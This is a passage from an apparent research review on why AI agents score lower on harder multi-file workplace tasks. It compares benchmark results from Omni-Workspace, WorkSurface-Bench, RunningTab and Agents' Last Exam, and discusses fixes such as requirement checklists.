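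The experiments used physics problems, chess boards, historical documents and graphs, but none gave people a folder with thousands of files. Workspace-Bench would be a good place to test experts on one, because it already has tasks for five different jobs. If logistics managers and researchers swapped tasks, testers could see how much of the experts' score depends on their field. Giving another group half the usual time would show whether experts keep their scores up by working longer. If experts did nearly as well outside their field and with half the time, a general ability to relate files would become much more plausible.

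Another useful experiment would keep the files the same and change only the rule in the email. The new definition would apply to everyone in one version and depend on the combination of office, customer type and product in the other. Halford's theory predicts that experts would take much longer or make more mistakes on the second version. If they were equally fast and accurate on both, the explanation would have to be chunking or segmentation.

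## Why do agents lose ground on harder tasks?

Agents do worse on harder tasks partly because those tasks have more steps, which give them more chances to fail. They also forget parts of the request, leave out information they have already read, and have trouble combining files of different kinds. Fixes for several of these problems usually raise scores. But few of the experiments show whether a fix helps more on hard tasks than on easy ones, as it would have to if the problem it addresses explained the decline.

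### How widespread the decline is

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents succeed less often on more complex tasks, drawing on 43 tests of agents. They automatically divided the available recordings of agents at work into purposeful steps, such as adjusting the fonts on a slide, and measured a task's complexity by counting its smallest steps. Even in software engineering, where agents do best, success dropped sharply as the number of steps rose. In most other fields, few tasks had more than six steps, so these tests reveal little about how agents handle complex work there.

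A count of steps measures what Wood called component complexity. It leaves out how the steps depend on each other, which is hard to estimate from a task's description. Because the steps come from the agents' own attempts, a roundabout attempt makes a task look more complex, and such attempts probably fail more often. The procedure merges repeated actions, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

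Agents also scored lower on harder tasks in a test that set its difficulty levels in advance. *Omni-Workspace* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 380 research tasks, each with a folder of 5 to 12 files such as videos, sound recordings, pictures and documents. L1 tasks only require the agent to inspect the files, search the web and reason. L2 tasks also require it to process the media, for example by separating two overlapping voices in a recording. All 18 models scored lower on L2. The best one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 72.8 out of 100 on L1 and 57.4 on L2.

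*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores on hard tasks, from a test of long professional projects developed with more than 250 industry experts. The best agent completed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier and under 10% in the hardest. Across the common pairings of model and harness, the average in the hardest tier was below 1%.

### More steps and repeated mistakes

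Agents would do somewhat worse on longer tasks even if they had no trouble with complexity, because a small chance of error at each step adds up. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found this effect even when models already had the full plan.

The same experiments found that mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. As the researchers increased the share of a model's earlier answers that were wrong, the model became less accurate on later steps. The effect was smaller when the model reasoned before each answer, as most current agents do, so it may matter less for them.

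If the effect of earlier errors were the main cause of the decline, an agent's hazard rate should rise as a task goes on. METR's data suggest that it falls. Earlier errors may still hurt agents on some tasks, but other influences seem to outweigh them.

### Missed links between files

The low edge scores in Workspace-Bench suggested that agents miss links between files, although the grading rules probably exaggerated the problem. Omni-Workspace allows a more direct comparison. It classifies a task as having a strong cross-file dependency if the agent needs information from one file to choose or interpret evidence in another. In one such task, the agent must identify a car manufacturer from a sound recording, then use the name to pick the right photograph from a motor show.

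Gemini 3 Flash scored 54.0 on the 297 tasks with a strong dependency and 61.5 on the 83 without one. The two groups contain different tasks, so the dependent ones may also be harder for other reasons, such as needing more media processing.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues then ran the same model without a workspace. They put the full contents of every file in the first request. The agent could still reason over many turns, search the web and do calculations, but it could not reopen a file, extract a section from it or process it.

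| Tasks | With workspace | Without | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cross-file dependency | 54.0 | 30.7 | 23.3 |
| No strong dependency | 61.5 | 43.2 | 18.3 |
| L1 | 60.9 | 41.0 | 19.9 |
| L2 | 49.1 | 24.0 | 25.1 |
| Agent must create a file and reuse it | 44.6 | 19.0 | 25.6 |
| No such reuse | 59.7 | 38.8 | 20.9 |

The average score fell by 22 points when the agent received every file at the start, which suggests that overlooking files isn't the main reason agents fail. The agent also lost its processing tools, which probably explains much of the loss on L2 tasks. But the score also fell by 20 points on L1 tasks, which don't require processing.

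The L1 result has two plausible explanations. With every video and recording in view at once, the model may have trouble picking out what matters. Or it may need to re-examine a file once it has identified what to look for, as intelligence analysts do when they find a gap in their explanation. The experiment changed both conditions together, so it can't separate their effects.

The table also shows that Gemini 3 Flash, with a workspace, scored 15 points lower on tasks where it had to create a file and reuse it later, a larger gap than the one for cross-file dependency. One likely reason for the lower score is that a mistake in that file carries over into everything the agent builds on it.

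### Choosing the wrong source

An agent can identify that it needs several sources and still look in the wrong places. *WorkSurface-Bench* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this separately from whether the agent answers correctly. It converts the five Workspace-Bench workspaces into three searchable sources: a document collection, a database of tables, and a graph of dependencies between files. It then uses these sources to produce 1,151 short questions with checkable answers, 488 of which require more than one source.

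Each model ran in six conditions, three of which show how much it helps to know the right sources. In the first of these, the agent chose freely among the sources. In the second, the instructions named the sources it needed. In the third, the instructions named those sources and the agent could use only them.

| Answer score | Free choice | Sources named | Named, others removed | Several sources needed: free choice | Several sources needed: sources named |
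|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48.7% | 58.6% | 56.1% | 32.2% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.9% | 65.7% | 70.7% | 50.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 78.8% | 75.3% | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | 68.1% | 61.9% | 38.9% | 48.2% |

Naming the sources helped three of the four models. DeepSeek scored slightly lower, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 gained nine points on questions that need several sources and less than two on every kind of question that needs only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gains were smaller but followed the same pattern. So for these two models, choosing the wrong source explains some of the decline on questions that need several sources.

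Most of GPT-5.5's decline remained, however. Even when told where to look, it scored 48.2% on questions that need several sources, compared with 73% to 88% on the three kinds that need one. In the third condition, all the models used almost exactly the right sources, but they found only 67% to 79% of the specific evidence and scored between 56% and 75%. Some failures therefore came from missing the right table or passage within the right source, and others presumably came from combining the evidence incorrectly. Agents also had to stop after eight rounds of tool use, which may have cut some longer searches short.

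This test's graph of file links is relevant to the idea that experts do better because they see how files relate. On questions that required only the graph, no model scored above 74% in any condition. If seeing the links were the only difficulty, agents that could look them up should have done better than that. But the questions are short and there are no human scores for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether having the graph would let agents catch up with experts on a full report.

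### Working across formats

Agents often read a parsed copy of a file, which is text extracted by software. A parsed copy is faster to search than the original but can lose the layout, formulas and charts. Errors can also occur when the two no longer match, for example if an agent corrects a figure in a spreadsheet and then quotes the old figure from the parsed copy.

*StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace that gives agents both views. When a file changes, the software marks its parsed copy as out of date until it makes a new one. To test how much each view matters, the researchers removed one at a time and kept the model, instructions and limit on tool use the same.

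Whether the originals or the parsed copies were more useful depended on the task. In OfficeQA Pro, agents have to search nearly 700 US Treasury bulletins for figures. Adding parsed copies to the originals raised scores there by 8 to 12 points. APEX-Agents covers tasks in consulting, banking and law, many of which require calculations on the files. Adding the originals to the parsed copies raised scores there by 5 to 9 points, but adding parsed copies to the originals raised them by only 1 to 4 points, which could be chance.

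In one APEX task, the agent had to read a guide to a survey's columns and then filter a workbook of 3,000 rows. With only the original files, it combined the filters wrongly. With only parsed copies, it found the guide but could not run the calculation on the workbook. With both, it found the guide and applied it correctly.

Agents also scored between 2.5 and 8.5 points higher on 57 file-editing tasks when they could review a list of their changes before submitting, though with so few tasks the size of the benefit is uncertain.

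Many tasks remained unsolved even when agents had better access to files. For at least one model, 188 of the 452 APEX tasks scored zero whichever views the agent had. Hua and colleagues attribute these failures to weaknesses in planning, domain reasoning and checking.

People may avoid some format problems because they work differently from agents. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) recorded people and agents doing the same tasks. Agents wrote code for nearly everything, even visual design, while people mostly used the programs' ordinary interfaces. Someone who opens a slide sees the chart and the text around it together, but an agent that extracts the text with a script may never look at the chart.

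### Forgetting the request and the evidence

A model works from its context, the material it receives each time the harness calls it. On a long task, the context fills with file contents, search results and the agent's earlier actions. The original request and an important figure may be thousands of lines apart by the time the agent writes its report.

*RunningTab* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents lose this way by running GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, three times on the 100 tasks of Workspace-Bench-Lite and sorting the rubrics it failed by cause. About 18% of the lost points were lost because the agent didn't open the right files. Another 51% were lost because the agent opened the right files but left out or distorted their contents in its finished work. The agent had seen 891 distinctive numbers that the rubrics asked for, and about a fifth of them were missing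 from its work.

In one task, the agent had to list ten purchase orders in a table. It found the information it needed, reading the orders one by one, including the largest, for ¥55,000, but the table it delivered had only one row.

Agents also did worse on tasks that involved more reading. When Baek and colleagues divided the tasks into thirds by how much text the agent had received, the rubric pass rate was 16 to 27 points lower in the third with the most text than in the third with the least, depending on the model. Long contexts may have lowered the pass rate, but an agent that gets stuck also keeps opening files, so the difficulty of the task could have led to the long contexts instead.

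With RunningTab, the paper's proposed fix, the agent first lists what the task requires. As the agent works, the harness stores a copy of everything it reads and a list of files it has seen but not opened. The agent can then ask to see each unmet requirement next to the stored passages that match it best. When the agent tries to finish, the harness shows it the unmet requirements once.

The researchers compared this with simply instructing the agent to list the requirements at the start and check them at the end.

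| Rubric pass rate | Ordinary agent | Agent keeps its own list | RunningTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 41.6% | 42.9% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 53.3% | 53.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.4% | 26.9% | 46.9% |

Having the agent keep its own list made little difference to two models' scores and lowered Gemini's. When the harness no longer stored what the agent read, GPT-5.4 nano's score fell back to 41.4%, about the same as the ordinary agent's. The stored record therefore seems to matter more than the instruction to keep track.

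Even with the record, GPT-5.4 nano left out many numbers it had seen, although the record contained 95% of them. In a separate check, the researchers gave it the full record and one requirement at a time, with the number blanked out, and it recovered 78% of the numbers. So the model could usually find the right figure when given a single requirement, but it often failed to look for that figure while writing the whole report. Long-term working memory is supposed to help experts with this, because a familiar term brings back what they read about it earlier.

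Wang, Zhao and colleagues found similar failures when they had a language model label the errors in 760 runs of Omni-Workspace. They counted 272 cases in which the agent omitted a requirement, replaced it, or wrongly treated it as complete. They also counted 414 mistakes in recognising what a picture, video or recording contained, which a better memory would not prevent.

Their fix, OmniFocus, makes two changes. After the agent has reviewed a video, picture or recording, the harness removes it from the context and keeps only the agent's notes. The agent also maintains a checklist of requirements, which the harness adds to every new request. The researchers tested the two changes separately and together.

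| Score | Neither | Notes only | Checklist only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.6 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 65.0 |

The checklist accounted for most of the gain. With it in place, clearing out the media raised scores by less than a point, even though this cut the input roughly in half. For these models, a crowded context seems to hurt performance mainly because the agent loses track of the task, and less because of the amount of material.

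The errors changed as this explanation predicts. With both changes, omitted requirements fell from 272 to 191, while mistakes in recognising media fell only from 414 to 407. This pattern is better evidence of a cause than a higher score alone, since extra instructions could raise scores for many reasons.

The OmniFocus checklist helped even though the agent wrote it, which seems to conflict with the RunningTab results. A likely explanation is that OmniFocus shows the model the current list at every turn, while in the RunningTab comparison the agent wrote its list at the start and newer material then pushed it further back in the context. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so this explanation would need a direct test.

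### Higher scores or a flatter slope?

A new model or a repair can raise scores at every level of difficulty but leave the decline on harder tasks as steep as before. The results for successive models in Omni-Workspace show why overall scores and the decline need separate explanations.

| Model | L1 | L2 | Points lost | Share of L1 score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5 | 41.9 | 11.6 | 22% |
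| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.8 | 57.4 | 15.4 | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 62.8 | 52.8 | 9.9 | 16% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68.7 | 59.9 | 8.8 | 13% |

Both newer models score higher than their predecessors at both difficulty levels. Gemini's decline on harder tasks grew in points but stayed about the same as a share of its starting score. Qwen's decline shrank slightly by both measures. This is the only sign in either family that the newer model loses less ground as tasks get harder, and the one-point difference could easily be chance.

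Of the repairs, RunningTab has the best evidence of reducing the decline on harder tasks. Averaged across the three models, it raised scores by about 8.4 points, and it helped twice as much on the third of tasks with the most reading as on the third with the least. If the gain on the middle third was halfway between the other two, the gains were roughly 6 points on the lightest third and 11 on the heaviest. That difference would cut only 5 or 6 points from a decline of 16 to 27. OmniFocus and StagedWorkspace also raised scores, but their published results don't compare the gains on easy and hard tasks.

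A few Workspace-Bench agents scored about the same on harder tasks as on easier ones, which also suggests that the harness affects how much scores fall as tasks get harder. But the harnesses differed in too many ways to identify which part was responsible.

Scores on Agents' Last Exam have risen quickly. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score of any agent, 24.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Claude Opus 5.5 later ranked first with 38.2% on an archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. On the newest leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 45.9%, and Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 43.4%.

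Part of that rise comes from a change of tasks. The archived leaderboard used 147 public tasks, and the new one uses 122. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 points higher on the new set than on the old one, and GPT-6 Astra scored 8 points higher (42.6% versus 34.2%). Agents have still improved substantially since June. On the older leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14 points above June's best. Agents have also improved on OSWorld 2.0, where the best one finished 20.6% of the tasks in June. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* now lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3%.

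None of these leaderboards breaks down the newest models' scores by difficulty. Agents' Last Exam has three tiers, called Near-Term, Full-Spectrum and Last-Exam, and the same overall improvement could have come about in very different ways. Suppose each tier had a third of the tasks:

| | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent | 40% | 30% | 2% | 24% |
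| Newer agent, no progress on the hardest tier | 60% | 52% | 2% | 38% |
| Newer agent, equal progress on every tier | 54% | 44% | 16% | 38% |

These figures are invented, except the overall scores, which were chosen to match the rise from 24% to 38%. The newer agent declines much more steeply than the earlier one in the second row, and exactly as steeply in the third. Agents average under 1% in the hardest tier, which suggests the second row is closer to the truth for agents in general, but the best of the newest models may now score above that average.
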